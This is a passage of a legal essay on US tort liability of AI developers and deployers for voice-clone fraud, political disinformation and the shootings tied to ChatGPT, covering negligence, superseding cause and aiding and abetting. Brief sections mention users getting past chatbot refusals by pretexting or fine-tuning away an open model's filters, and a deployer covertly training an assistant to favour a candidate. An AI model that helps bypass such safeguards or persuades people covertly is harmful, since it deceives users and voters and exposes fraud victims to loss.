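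The amount of testing required is more debatable. Choi writes that a reasonable developer must know the field's common techniques but need not adopt the latest research. He adds that decades of effort have produced no agreed definition of reasonable software development, and that, according to the US government's framework for managing AI risk, there is no consensus on how to measure that risk. If an agency wrote clearer standards, a company that ignored them would have trouble defending itself. Compliance would be persuasive but not conclusive evidence of care.

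A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up the ability to monitor and ban users, and will almost never know about a particular user. A plaintiff would therefore have to argue that publishing the weights itself raised the risk unreasonably. The developer would point to the benefits for researchers and small businesses, and losing those benefits counts as part of the burden of withholding the model. If similar models were already free to download, withholding one more would have prevented very little harm.

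That second argument is strong for ordinary voice cloning today, but it would be weaker for the first open model with a new capability. Choi thinks a developer has a stronger claim that harm was unforeseeable when others have retrained its model and it behaves quite differently. But developers know that users strip safeguards from open models, so one that relied on easily removed filters could hardly claim that their removal was unforeseeable.

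The user's duty is simpler, because nobody may lie to get another person's money. A user who means to deceive has committed fraud, however carefully he did it. Negligence matters more for people like Paul Carpenter, the magician who made the Biden recording for $150 and, by his own account, did not know how Kramer would use it. A reasonable person who receives a script in which the president tells Democrats not to vote would at least ask what it is for. It is much less certain that Carpenter owed voters a duty to ask, because negligence law does not usually compensate the kind of injury they suffered.

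### The suits over two shootings

The cases about shootings test most directly whether an AI company must protect strangers from a user. A gunman opened fire at Florida State University in April 2025 after allegedly consulting ChatGPT. In British Columbia, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother on February 10, 2026, then five students and a teacher at a school in Tumbler Ridge, and then herself.

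OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a woman's suit over the Florida State University shooting, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A widow who says that ChatGPT helped him plan the attack has replied that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The number of suits is still growing. Cross (2026), in *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*, reports that Reese Gourley, a survivor, sued in August, and Madison Askins' *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* names Sam Altman as a defendant as well as the company.

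The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs have a stronger case on knowledge, because OpenAI's own systems had flagged the shooter's account. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that both sides agree OpenAI shut the account in 2025 and that she opened another. According to the plaintiffs, automated systems flagged the first account that June for "gun violence activity and planning", and the investigators who read the conversations found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Canadian police, but company leaders refused. Thirty complaints filed on September 2, 2026 also allege that the refusal came from the department responsible for public relations, under Chris Lehane.

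Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the claim about Lehane "absolutely false" and said that public relations played no part. OpenAI says it learned of the second account only after the attack. Its stated policy is to notify the police when conversations show "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The attack came eight months after the flag, so OpenAI has some basis for arguing that the danger did not look imminent. Altman has still apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

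On the plaintiffs' account, the facts resemble *Tarasoff*, because professionals judged one person dangerous and nobody warned the people at risk. But a therapist has a patient, and a court may not think a chatbot company has a comparable relationship with each of its users. The plaintiffs sued in California, where the state's supreme court held in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021) that a defendant that did not create the danger has no duty to protect people from it without a special relationship, however foreseeable the harm. The plaintiffs therefore have good reason to allege more than a failure to warn. The first suits, in April, claimed that the model GPT-4o itself played a crucial role in the events, Michigan Public (2026) reported.

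The courts have not reached that question. British Columbia's government joined the litigation in September, also alleging that OpenAI's leaders rejected a recommendation to notify the police (Law360, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*). That month OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss. It argued that the cases belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are and whose laws on policing, guns and mental health are at issue (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The judge does not appear to have ruled on the motions, but in early December a California judge ordered the release of the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT (The Canadian Press, 2026, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*). If OpenAI succeeds in moving the cases to Canada, they may never produce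 an American ruling on the duty to warn.

### How far the reasoning would carry over to fraud

A ruling that OpenAI should have called the police would be of limited help to fraud victims. Courts are readier to impose a duty when lives are at stake, and a judge could confine the ruling to threats of violence. A developer is also less likely to recognise a fraud than a shooting that a user describes planning, because a request to write a plea for bail money could come from a scammer, a novelist or a bank training its staff. Even a developer that suspected a scam would seldom know whom to warn, because users usually do not say whom they will call.

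Other differences favour the fraud victim. Reporting someone to the police over a private conversation can do serious harm if the company is wrong, while requiring proof of consent before cloning a voice delays an honest customer by a few minutes. OpenAI did ban the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account, and the dispute is over whether it had to do more, whereas the retiree complains that the app never even asked for proof. She would do better to rely on *Remsburg* and the identity-theft cases and argue that the app raised the risk by supplying the voice. Her case would then not necessarily suffer if the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs lost on the duty to warn.

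She would still have to overcome the courts' reluctance to compensate purely financial loss. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Yale law professor Ramakrishnan (2026) proposes relaxing this limit in some AI cases by giving developers a duty to prevent economic or emotional injury when a model's behavior is closely analogous to serious human wrongdoing. Ramakrishnan would also let a plaintiff in such a case reach the jury without further proof of carelessness, much as product liability law sometimes requires no further proof of a defect when a product obviously malfunctions.

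This would help someone deceived over several weeks by a chatbot that made up the story itself. It fits the retiree's case less well, because the voice model only read out a script and the caller did the lying. The distinction may become less important as scammers hand over whole conversations to AI agents.

### Whether liability discourages companies from looking

Ramakrishnan favours negligence as the main law for AI developers, but he warns that the threat of liability discourages them from investigating and disclosing risks. A company that studies how scammers use its model creates documents that a plaintiff can use to prove it knew of the danger, while a company that never looks has no such documents. This is especially worrying because society relies largely on developers to discover what their models can do.

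The Tumbler Ridge suits show how liability could discourage companies from monitoring their users. The most damaging allegation is that OpenAI's investigators recognised a threat and recommended action. If the company had employed nobody to read flagged conversations, the plaintiffs would have had a much weaker case that it knew of the threat. OpenAI also publishes accounts of the influence operations it finds, such as the Russian and Iranian campaigns it described in October 2026. Its lawyers might advise against this if each account helped someone to sue.

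Ignorance is no defence in principle, since a jury can find that a reasonable developer would have tested its model. But the plaintiff must then show what the missing test would have revealed and what the company would have done about it, which is hard without the company's documents. Choi sees an advantage in the customary standard because it makes experts describe industry practice in open court. Those experts would be describing what companies usually do, however, and might not reveal what one company found out about its own model.

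Lawmakers could instead protect AI companies' internal safety reviews from use in lawsuits. Most American states keep hospitals' internal reviews of medical errors out of malpractice suits so that doctors will speak frankly, and federal courts generally don't let a plaintiff use safety improvements made after an accident as proof of earlier carelessness. A similar privilege for AI companies would encourage them to look for problems, but it would also have denied the Tumbler Ridge families their best evidence.

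Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability rules would be enough. He wants regulation before release, with government bodies or credibly neutral experts checking that developers investigate their risks properly. His argument seems strongest for dangers that nobody yet understands. Consumer Reports and the Consumer Federation have already published the weaknesses behind voice fraud, so a voice company that declined to test its own consent check in late 2026 would gain little from not knowing the result.

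## When a criminal's act cuts off liability: proximate and superseding cause

A jury might agree with the retiree that the company behind the voice app was careless to skip a consent check, and that a check would have saved her $200,000. The company's lawyers would still argue that a stranger abroad chose to defraud her, so he alone should be liable for the loss. They would call his crime a superseding cause, which relieves an earlier careless party of liability. Some version of this argument comes up in any negligence claim against a developer or deployer over an influence operation, because someone else chose to deceive the victim.

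Courts once accepted the argument readily. In *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge* (1910), a railway's tank car derailed and spilled gasoline into a Louisville street. A man struck a match, and the explosion injured a bystander. Witnesses disagreed about whether he was lighting a cigar or trying to start a fire. Kentucky's highest court held that the railway could be liable if the man had been careless but not if he had acted out of malice, because nobody has to anticipate other people's crimes. Under that rule the retiree would lose immediately. Most American courts now consider whether the defendant should have guarded against the crime.

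### Foreseeability and harm within the risk

The most common test is foreseeability. New York's courts ask whether the later act was a normal or foreseeable consequence of the situation the defendant's carelessness created. The leading case is *Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting* (1980). A contractor had put too little protection around a hole in the street where workers were sealing a gas main. A driver who had not taken his epilepsy medicine had a seizure, drove into the site and hit a worker, and a kettle of boiling enamel spilled over him. The contractor could not have predicted the seizure, but a car entering the site was the obvious danger, so the court upheld the jury's verdict for the worker.

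Whether a crime was foreseeable depends largely on how broadly a court describes it. It is very easy to foresee that a criminal will use a cloned voice to cheat an old person, but not that a man abroad will talk a particular retiree into ignoring her bank's warning. Courts generally hold that a defendant need only have foreseen the type of harm, not the exact way it came about. But they have no rule for how broadly to define the type, and each side's lawyers choose the description that suits them.

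Section 29 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts tries to reduce this freedom by limiting a defendant's liability to harms that result from the risks that made its conduct careless. The Restatement's example is a hunter who hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it and breaks her toe. The injury would not have happened without the hunter's carelessness, but he isn't liable for it. Handing a child a loaded gun is careless because someone might get shot, and the broken toe did not result from that risk.

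Section 34 applies the same test when another person's independent act also helped cause the harm, and it makes no special exception for crimes. Under Section 19, which covers the earlier question of breach, a person can be careless because their conduct foreseeably combines with or permits somebody else's misconduct. A landlord who never repairs the lock on a building's front door is careless mainly because burglars and muggers could get in, so he can hardly argue that a mugger's crime relieves him of liability.

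These sections fit the retiree's claim. If skipping a consent check was careless, it was careless because impostors would clone other people's voices, and an impostor cloned her grandchild's. But the American Law Institute wrote the sections for physical and emotional harm, so a court would be applying them to her lost money by analogy.

Many judges still use the older Restatement (Second), which gives the defendant more arguments. Section 442 lists six factors for deciding whether a later act is a superseding cause. A court considers whether the act caused a different kind of harm from the one the defendant's carelessness threatened, whether it looks extraordinary in hindsight, and whether it operated independently of the situation the defendant had created. It also considers whether a third person was responsible, whether that person wronged the victim and would be liable to her, and how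 blameworthy he was. The app would stress that the caller was a thief acting deliberately. The retiree would reply that voice fraud is the kind of harm that lax controls on voice cloning threaten, and that it is not extraordinary in 2026.

Two later sections deal with crimes directly. Under section 448, a crime relieves a defendant of liability if the defendant's carelessness merely gave the criminal an opportunity, unless the defendant should have realised that somebody might take it. Under section 449, a crime never relieves the defendant if the likelihood of that crime was one of the hazards that made its conduct careless. The Restatement (Third) applies the same idea as section 449, and the app's superseding-cause defence looks weak under either version.

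Section 449 helps a plaintiff only if the defendant had a duty to guard against the crime. A judge who thinks the connection between a company and a crime is too weak can therefore reject liability by finding no duty, without discussing superseding cause.

### Four cases about other people's crimes

*Kush v. City of Buffalo* (1983) applied the rule in a victim's favor. Two teenagers with summer jobs at a public school stole chemicals from an unlocked storeroom and hid them in the bushes outside. An eight-year-old found the chemicals and was playing with them when they exploded and burned him. New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, rejected the city's argument that the theft was a superseding cause, because the school had a duty to keep dangerous chemicals away from children and should have prevented children from stealing them.

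The same court reached the opposite result in *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001). Relatives of people killed with handguns, and one survivor, Steven Fox, sued the makers in federal court, arguing that their careless marketing and distribution had supplied an underground market. Investigators had recovered only one of the guns, so the trial judge let the plaintiffs proceed without proving who had made each of the others. The jury awarded Fox and his mother $4 million and found three makers liable for a combined 13% or so of that sum, based on each maker's share of the national handgun market. The federal appeals court then asked the Court of Appeals whether New York law required gun makers to take reasonable care in marketing and distributing their guns.

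The court held that the gun makers owed these plaintiffs no duty. A gun passed from the maker to a distributor and then a shop, and often through several later owners or a thief, before it reached the person who fired it. The judges thought the connection too remote and worried about limitless liability for other people's acts. They also found that the plaintiffs had not shown how much carelessly distributed guns had added to the danger from guns in general. The court left open whether better evidence could support a duty in a later case.

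Few such cases followed. A 2005 federal statute protects gun makers from most of these suits, and in 2025 the Supreme Court decided Mexico's claim against Smith & Wesson on whether gun makers had knowingly helped traffickers. No comparable statute protects the makers of voice tools.

In *Remsburg v. Docusearch* (2003), a New Hampshire case, an online broker sold Amy Boyer's workplace address to Liam Youens, who killed her. The path from broker to killer was much shorter because Youens dealt with the broker directly. He bought Boyer's Social Security number, and then the broker's contractor got the workplace address by phoning her and lying about who was calling. The state's supreme court based the broker's duty on an exception for conduct that creates an unreasonable risk of a crime. It did not decide whether the broker had been careless.

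The voice app is closer to the broker than to the gun makers because it dealt directly with the criminal and supplied an imitation of one particular person. Its records would also meet the *Hamilton* court's complaint about evidence, because they show which voice the caller cloned and when. The main difference is that the app deceived nobody, whereas the broker's side deceived Boyer to get the information.

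None of the harm in those three cases was financial, so *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018) is more useful to a fraud victim. Hackers stole the personal details of about 62,000 current and former employees of UPMC, a Pittsburgh hospital group, and used them to file false tax returns. Pennsylvania's supreme court let the employees sue for negligence. It held that the hackers' crime did not remove UPMC's duty, because storing the data without proper security had created the risk, and that the economic loss rule did not bar the claim. However, the employees had a relationship with UPMC, which required them to hand over the data, while the retiree has no relationship with the app.

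### The Buffalo shooting

*Patterson v. Meta* contains the fullest recent argument about superseding cause and technology companies. On May 14, 2022, 18-year-old Payton Gendron drove more than 200 miles to a supermarket in a mostly Black neighbourhood of Buffalo, New York. He fired about 60 rounds, killing ten people and wounding three, and streamed the attack live on Twitch. He had planned it for months and believed in the "great replacement", a conspiracy theory that elites are deliberately replacing white populations. He pleaded guilty in state court and is serving a life sentence.

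Survivors and relatives sued Gendron's parents and many others, including the companies behind Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Reddit, Snapchat, Discord, Twitch and 4chan. According to the Appellate Division, Fourth Department's decision in *Patterson v Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), they alleged that recommendation algorithms had fed Gendron a steady stream of racist and violent posts. They also alleged that the companies had designed their platforms to be addictive, with features such as streaks, badges and trophies for frequent users, and that the addiction had isolated him and left him open to radicalisation. The trial judge, Paula Feroleto, refused to dismiss the claims in March 2024.

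The companies appealed to the Appellate Division, New York's intermediate appeals court, and won three to two on July 25, 2025. Justice Stephen Lindley wrote for the majority that Section 230 barred the claims because they depended on what other people had posted. He followed the Fourth Circuit's ruling in the Charleston case, *M.P. v. Meta*. He added that the First Amendment would protect recommendations even if they were the platforms' own speech, which he described as a "Heads I Win, Tails You Lose" position for the companies.

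He also wrote that if the plaintiffs' claim were about addiction alone, it would fail because Gendron's unforeseeable crimes broke the chain of causation. Nobody could plausibly allege that Gendron would have murdered Black people if he had been addicted to cooking tutorials or cat videos.

Justice Henry Nowak, joined by Justice Tracey Bannister, dissented. He argued that social media platforms are products, and that the plaintiffs could sue over features unrelated to any particular post, such as overnight notifications and obstacles to deleting an account. He cited *Derdiarian* for the principle that proximate cause is a question for the factfinder, and he thought the pleading stage was too early for judges to decide it.

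The case reached the Court of Appeals in September 2026, and on November 23 the court ruled four to three for the companies, mostly for a different reason. The unsigned majority opinion is six paragraphs long, according to the law professor Goldman (2026), in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*. For Meta, Google and Reddit, the majority found no proximate cause even accepting the plaintiffs' allegations as true. It said the shooting was not a "natural and foreseeable consequence" of how the companies had designed and run their platforms, and it called the shooter's conduct "so extraordinary as to sever the causal chain as a matter of law".

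The phrase "as a matter of law" means that the judges decided the question themselves instead of leaving it to a jury. According to Reuters' *Social media companies not liable for Buffalo mass shooting* (2026), Judge Jenny Rivera, who dissented, thought jurors should decide whether mass shootings are now so common that the companies were on notice that their products could trigger one. *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting* (Peltz, 2026) reports that she also drew on Gendron's diary, in which he called himself an online "addict" whose "mental health has seriously degraded".

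Judge Caitlin Halligan cast the fourth vote for the companies but wrote separately. She agreed with the dissenters that the plaintiffs had properly alleged that the platforms were addictive by design, and had little doubt that a young user could connect such a design to damage to their own mental health. But she objected to extending that reasoning to Gendron's victims, because he had researched and planned the attack in detail and it was extraordinarily violent. She wrote that if a link between using social media and one user's harmful act were enough, liability would "sweep broadly, to say the least".

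Halligan added that she knew of no court that had held provocative content to be the proximate cause of a violent crime. The closest exception is probably the *Soldier of Fortune* case, but the advertisement there put a customer in touch with a killer rather than persuading a peaceful reader to kill.

Rivera is right that mass shootings are no longer rare, but under the Restatement (Third), a court would ask which risks made the addictive features careless. The obvious ones are lost sleep, isolation and worse mental health among young users, and the murder of strangers is far removed from them. If the carelessness had been feeding violent racist material to a troubled teenager, violence against the people it targets would be much closer to the risk. The plaintiffs could not rely fully on that argument, because a claim about the posts themselves runs into Section 230. Focusing on addiction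 helped them avoid the statute but made causation harder to show. Halligan noticed this difficulty too, since the plaintiffs had acknowledged that the content was a necessary link in the causal chain.

#### The messaging services and the questions left open

The court treated Discord, Amazon, Twitch (which Amazon owns) and 4chan separately. The plaintiffs accepted that services such as Discord and Twitch did not use recommendation algorithms, so their case against those companies depended on the claim that the services were addictive. The majority upheld the dismissal under Section 230 because the complaints never specified the addictive features that would take these companies outside the statute. The dissenters agreed that the claims against Twitch, Discord and 4chan should be dismissed, because the complaints had not properly alleged that those products were addictive.

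Reuters reported that the ruling left in place the lower court's finding that the platforms were immune. On Goldman's reading, the majority relied on Section 230 only for those platforms, a separate group from Meta, Google and Reddit, so it did not decide whether the statute protects those three companies when their algorithms recommend a post. According to the New York Court of Appeals' *Case Issue Statements* (2026), the court's calendar had also listed the question of whether social media platforms count as products. Four judges, Halligan and the three dissenters, accepted that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged harmful design, which should encourage plaintiffs in ordinary addiction cases.

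A footnote further limits the decision to cases in which the features allegedly harmed the shooter rather than the plaintiffs directly. Goldman thinks the majority added it to win Halligan's vote, and speculates that Rivera's long dissent began as the majority opinion. The families were considering their options after the ruling, but they would probably find it hard to persuade the US Supreme Court to hear the claims against the largest platforms, because New York's judges decided those claims on state law.

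The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California has taken a more selective approach in suits by school districts over the cost of students' social media addiction. It found that unforeseeable acts by third parties broke the chain of causation for some of the alleged harms, but it generally let the claims go ahead. A judge worried about remote harms can therefore exclude them without dismissing the whole case.

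Few fraud victims will face a defence as strong as the one in *Patterson*. The platforms Gendron used allegedly changed what he wanted to do, and he then carried out the attack with a rifle. The retiree's caller already wanted to steal, and the app supplied the means. Her claim also does not depend on what the caller read or watched. OpenAI can rely on *Patterson* more directly in the suits over the Florida and British Columbia shootings, although plaintiffs there allege a closer connection between ChatGPT and the violence.

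### A scam that the maker warned about

If the developer in the retiree's case had also published a safety page warning that criminals clone relatives' voices to ask for bail money, the retiree's lawyer would show it to the jury as evidence that the developer foresaw both the crime and the method. Under section 449, a company can hardly use a crime it predicted as an excuse for failing to guard against it. The warning would not help the developer much, because the criminal using the model is more likely to read it than the person he calls.

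If this tempted companies to stop publishing warnings, they would gain little. The FCC gave the cloned voice of a family member as an example in its 2024 ruling on AI calls, so a voice company could not credibly claim that it had never thought of the idea.

The app has no good superseding-cause argument on these facts. It had agreed to collect proof of consent, which is meant to stop people from cloning a voice that isn't theirs. It would probably point to the bank, which suspected a scam and sent the money anyway. But under section 452 of the Restatement (Second), a third person's failure to prevent a harm does not ordinarily relieve the party whose carelessness created the risk of liability for it.

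The retiree's decision to pay doesn't break the chain of causation either, because the caller used the voice the app had made to persuade her. Her choice to ignore the bank's warning may still reduce her damages, since a jury can assign her a percentage of the fault.

The developer has a better argument under section 452, which also recognises that responsibility for preventing a harm can sometimes shift entirely from one party to another. The second party's failure then relieves the first of liability. The developer would say its licence shifted responsibility to the app, which promised to collect proof of consent and dealt with every customer. Courts consider factors such as how dangerous the situation was, how reliable the other party seemed and whether the two had a contract.

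The retiree would answer that the developer was still involved with the app. It was presumably still earning fees from the app, could have ended the licence, and could have found the problem by signing up as a customer. The app's neglect was also the specific risk that a check by the developer would have addressed. If the developer had carried out regular checks and the app had cheated on them, the argument that responsibility had shifted to the app would be strong. On these facts a jury could reasonably go either way, and a judge persuaded by the *Hamilton* reasoning might not let the question reach the jury.

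### A user who gets round the safeguards

Now suppose the app had asked for a live consent statement and the caller had beaten the check. Superseding cause adds less than it seems to. If the check was reasonable, the app took enough care and the retiree's claim fails for lack of breach. If playing a recording into the microphone would defeat the check, the app was careless to rely on it, and a scammer exploiting that weakness is the expected result.

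Product liability law treats tampering differently in some states. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine to speed up production, and a worker injured his hand through it. New York's Court of Appeals ruled for the manufacturer, holding that a manufacturer must design a reasonably safe product but need not design one that is "impossible to abuse" or whose safety features nobody can circumvent. A developer would cite this ruling to defend a model whose refusals a user had bypassed with prompts, or an open-weight model whose filters a user had removed.

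The analogy is strongest where the user did real work, such as collecting thousands of examples and training the model to stop refusing. It is much weaker where he told a chatbot that the bail plea was for a play, because he altered nothing and an ordinary customer could have done the same by accident.

New York softened the rule in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), which concerned a teenager who lost his hand in a meat grinder after his employer had removed the guard. The court held that a manufacturer may have to warn about the danger of a modification it could foresee, even if the modification defeats a claim over the design. Liriano could have heeded a warning on the grinder, but this duty does little for the retiree, because she never sees the voice model and the person who strips its safeguards is usually the one who means to cheat her.

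Other states let a jury decide whether the maker should have foreseen the alteration. Developers of open-weight models would have trouble there, since they know that people routinely remove such filters. The plaintiff would argue that the developer was careless to publish a model whose only protection could be removed, and that the removal was therefore part of the risk. The developer's best reply would be that its model was not a factual cause of the harm, because a scammer who could not get it could probably have downloaded another.

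### Persuasion, propaganda and the robocall

Fraud passes these tests more easily than disinformation because it has a shorter path to the harm. A scam caller tells one person a lie, and she pays because she believes it. She decided to pay based on false facts that the caller supplied, so a court will not treat her decision as independent. A political message usually causes harm only if it changes enough people's minds and then their votes. Those people have other sources of information and their own reasons, and courts are used to treating a voter's choice as the voter's own.

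If a deployer licenses a general-purpose assistant, trains it further to favour one candidate and doesn't tell its customers, it can't claim that someone else's act superseded its own, because it is the deceiver. The developer can make that claim about the deployer's act, but its success would depend on what the developer knew. If the developer's rules forbid covert political persuasion and it ignored signs that the deployer was breaking them, the deployer's conduct was a risk it should have guarded against. A plaintiff would still have to connect the assistant to an injury, which would be hard given how little hidden persuasion moved opinion in the experiment by Velez and colleagues.

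If the deployer had trained the same assistant to recommend a worthless investment, the developer's carelessness could have been the same. But the victims could show what the assistant told them, what they bought and how much they lost. A court would have much less trouble finding that their losses were within the risk.

When a state-run campaign spreads through innocent people, as the Russian operators' fake research centre did through its unwitting local staff, the causal chain between the operator and the harm grows longer. Innocent sharing does not end the liability of whoever started the lie. Under section 576 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a defamer is also responsible for harm from repetition that he intended or should reasonably have expected, and operators of this kind want people to repeat what they publish.

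Holding the developer responsible for the result is much harder, because some courts require more than foreseeability. They may not find the developer liable even if every step was foreseeable in general terms, given that everyone knows governments spread propaganda and people share it.

In *Fields v. Twitter* (2018), the widows of two American contractors killed by a police officer in Jordan sued Twitter under the Anti-Terrorism Act for letting the Islamic State, which claimed the attack, use its service. The Ninth Circuit held that the statute required some direct relationship between Twitter's conduct and the deaths, and that the widows had not alleged one. A developer whose model had polished an operator's English would make the same argument in an ordinary negligence case, citing *Hamilton*. The judge would not have to follow *Fields*, which interpreted a particular statute, but the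 concern about endless liability is the same.

The New Hampshire robocall was political, but it led to harm almost as directly as the phone fraud did. A voter who stayed home because the president's voice told her to save her vote would have acted on a false suggestion about how voting works, without any friend or news report passing it along. If she sued ElevenLabs for negligence, the company would point to Steve Kramer's deception and to the calling firms that delivered it. She could answer that ElevenLabs had foreseen this kind of misuse, since its own rules restricted the cloning of politicians' voices. She would have a reasonable argument on proximate cause. If she lost, it would more likely be because negligence law does not compensate a lost vote.

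Kathy Sullivan would be in a different position, because strangers rang her after Kramer displayed her family's phone number on the calls. Letting customers clone a president's voice is careless because listeners may believe the voice, but it does not make displaying a false number any easier. Her claim against ElevenLabs would therefore resemble the example of the shotgun and the broken toe, where the harm did not come from the risk that made the conduct careless. The same test would favour her against Lingo, the carrier that vouched for the number without checking it, because the check exists to stop callers from using somebody else's number.

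## Liability for knowingly helping a deception

The retiree could lose her negligence claim because of the economic loss rule, the lack of a duty to strangers or the caller's crime, however careless the company behind the voice app was. These obstacles mostly disappear if she can prove that the company knew it was helping a fraud. She would then be suing over its part in the caller's wrong, which lawyers call secondary liability. The economic loss rule generally doesn't protect people who join in a fraud, and a company can hardly call a crime a superseding cause if it knew about the crime and helped anyway. But proving what the company knew is harder than proving what it should have known.

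### What counts as aiding and abetting

The usual form of secondary liability for fraud is aiding and abetting. Many courts take the definition from section 876(b) of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, which makes a person liable for someone else's tort if they know the other person is breaching a duty and substantially help or encourage them. The plaintiff must prove the underlying tort as well as the defendant's knowledge and substantial help or encouragement.

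The help can look ordinary. In *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), Bernard Welch had burgled houses around Washington for years, and during one burglary he shot and killed a doctor, Michael Halberstam. Linda Hamilton, who lived with Welch, never went with him on the burglaries, but she typed letters to the buyers of the stolen goods and kept the accounts. She said she knew nothing about the burglaries, but the courts did not believe her. A federal appeals court held her liable for the killing because she knew she was part of something illegal and violence was a foreseeable result.

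A chatbot that polishes a scammer's letters does work much like Hamilton's, so a plaintiff suing an AI company will usually find it harder to prove that the company knew of the scam than that it helped. The same difficulty arises when victims of Ponzi schemes, which pay early investors with later investors' money, sue the schemers' banks. Most courts require proof that the bank actually knew of the fraud, and transfers that a careful banker would have questioned usually aren't enough. Some states have not settled whether the claim exists. The Texas Supreme Court noted in 2017 that it had never decided the question.

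The need for an underlying tort also rules out aiding-and-abetting liability in many political cases, because a developer isn't liable for helping someone lie if nobody could sue the liar. For example, if an operator uses a chatbot to write articles that blame the wrong country for a war but defame no one, the developer is not liable in tort for helping, even if it knew exactly what the operator was doing.

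### Three Supreme Court rulings for the companies

Between 2023 and 2026, the Supreme Court refused three times to hold companies liable for other people's misuse of a lawful product or service. All three cases involved federal statutes, so they don't bind a state court hearing a fraud claim. They will still influence such a court, because the Supreme Court relied heavily on judge-made law in the first two.

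*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) arose from an Islamic State attack on the Reina nightclub in Istanbul that killed Nawras Alassaf and 38 other people. His family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a 2016 statute that lets American victims of terrorism sue anyone who aids an attack "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". Congress pointed to *Halberstam* as the framework for such claims, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism*. The family alleged that the companies knew the group was recruiting and raising money on their services, that their algorithms promoted its posts, and that they removed too few of its accounts.

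The Court unanimously ruled for the companies. It held that aiding and abetting means "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing" (Willamette Law Online, *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh*, 2023). The companies had treated the Islamic State like any of their billion other users, and the family had shown no close link between the services and this attack. But Justice Clarence Thomas's opinion suggested that a platform might be liable if it deliberately chose to promote a particular terrorist group's posts.

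In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), Mexico sued seven American gun manufacturers over guns that reached drug cartels. The federal statute protecting gun makers barred an ordinary negligence claim but has an exception for knowing violations of gun sales laws, so Mexico argued that the manufacturers had aided and abetted illegal sales by dealers. The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) reproduces much of Justice Elena Kagan's opinion. She had "little doubt" that some dealers sold to traffickers and that the manufacturers knew it. But Mexico had not named the dealers or pointed to any particular sale, and the manufacturers sold to independent distributors, two steps away from the crime.

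Kagan wrote that a plaintiff who accuses a company of helping with a whole category of crimes must show help that is "pervasive, systemic, and culpable". Failing to act rarely counts as such help unless the company had an independent duty to act. She also rejected the argument that the manufacturers had courted the cartels by making military-style rifles and guns with Spanish-language names, because many law-abiding customers like them too.

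*Cox v. Sony*, which the Court decided on March 25, 2026, concerned music piracy. Cox provides internet access to about six million subscribers. Over about two years, a firm working for the record companies sent Cox 163,148 notices that particular connections had shared pirated files. Cox sent warnings and suspended accounts, but it cut off only 32 subscribers for piracy, compared with hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion.

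In *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* (2026), the justices of the Supreme Court of the United States all agreed that Cox, an internet provider, was not liable for its customers' copyright infringement. Justice Thomas wrote for seven of them that a service provider is liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A copyright owner can prove this intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement or tailored its service to it, meaning that the service has no substantial lawful use. Cox had discouraged piracy, and internet access has many substantial lawful uses, so continuing to serve known infringers did not make Cox liable.

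Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought the majority had ruled out ordinary aiding-and-abetting liability without a good reason. Under its rule, she wrote, a provider could sell a connection without liability to a customer who said that another provider had cut him off for piracy. She would let a plaintiff prove intent through knowledge. Someone who gives a gun to a person he is certain will shoot somebody can be liable for the shooting, even if he doesn't want it to happen. Cox was not liable under this test either, because each infringement notice identified only a connection, and Cox couldn't tell whether a member of the household or a neighbour using the Wi-Fi was the pirate.

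Sotomayor's opinion is probably the better guide to a fraud case. The majority was interpreting a copyright statute that doesn't mention secondary liability, and it was reluctant to add any. A state court hearing a fraud claim would start from section 876(b), which requires only knowledge and substantial help. Fraud defendants will cite the majority anyway. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, predicts that trademark defendants will too, although the Court's trademark standard makes a company liable if it keeps supplying someone it "knows or has reason to know" is infringing.

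### What would be enough

All three rulings rest on the idea that a company offering a general service to everyone on the same terms does not become an accomplice just because it knows that some customers misuse the service, even if it could do more to stop them. The plaintiff needs evidence that the company gave the wrongdoer special treatment, encouraged the wrong, or sold something made for committing it.

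Kagan's example of special treatment is *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), a criminal case about a mail-order pharmacy that sold morphine to a small-town doctor, John Tate. An average doctor needed at most 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. Tate was buying 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, which is at least 300 times as much morphine a year. The pharmacy gave him discounts on his largest orders and used high-pressure sales methods, after the Bureau of Narcotics had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a source. The Court upheld the pharmacy's conspiracy conviction.

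The leading case on encouragement is *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), about two companies that gave away file-sharing software. The software had lawful uses, but the companies had pursued former users of Napster, a service that the courts had effectively shut down for piracy. They had also built no filters, and their advertising revenue rose as people used the software more. The Court said that the lack of filters would not have been enough by itself, but that together with the other evidence it helped show that the companies wanted people to infringe copyright.

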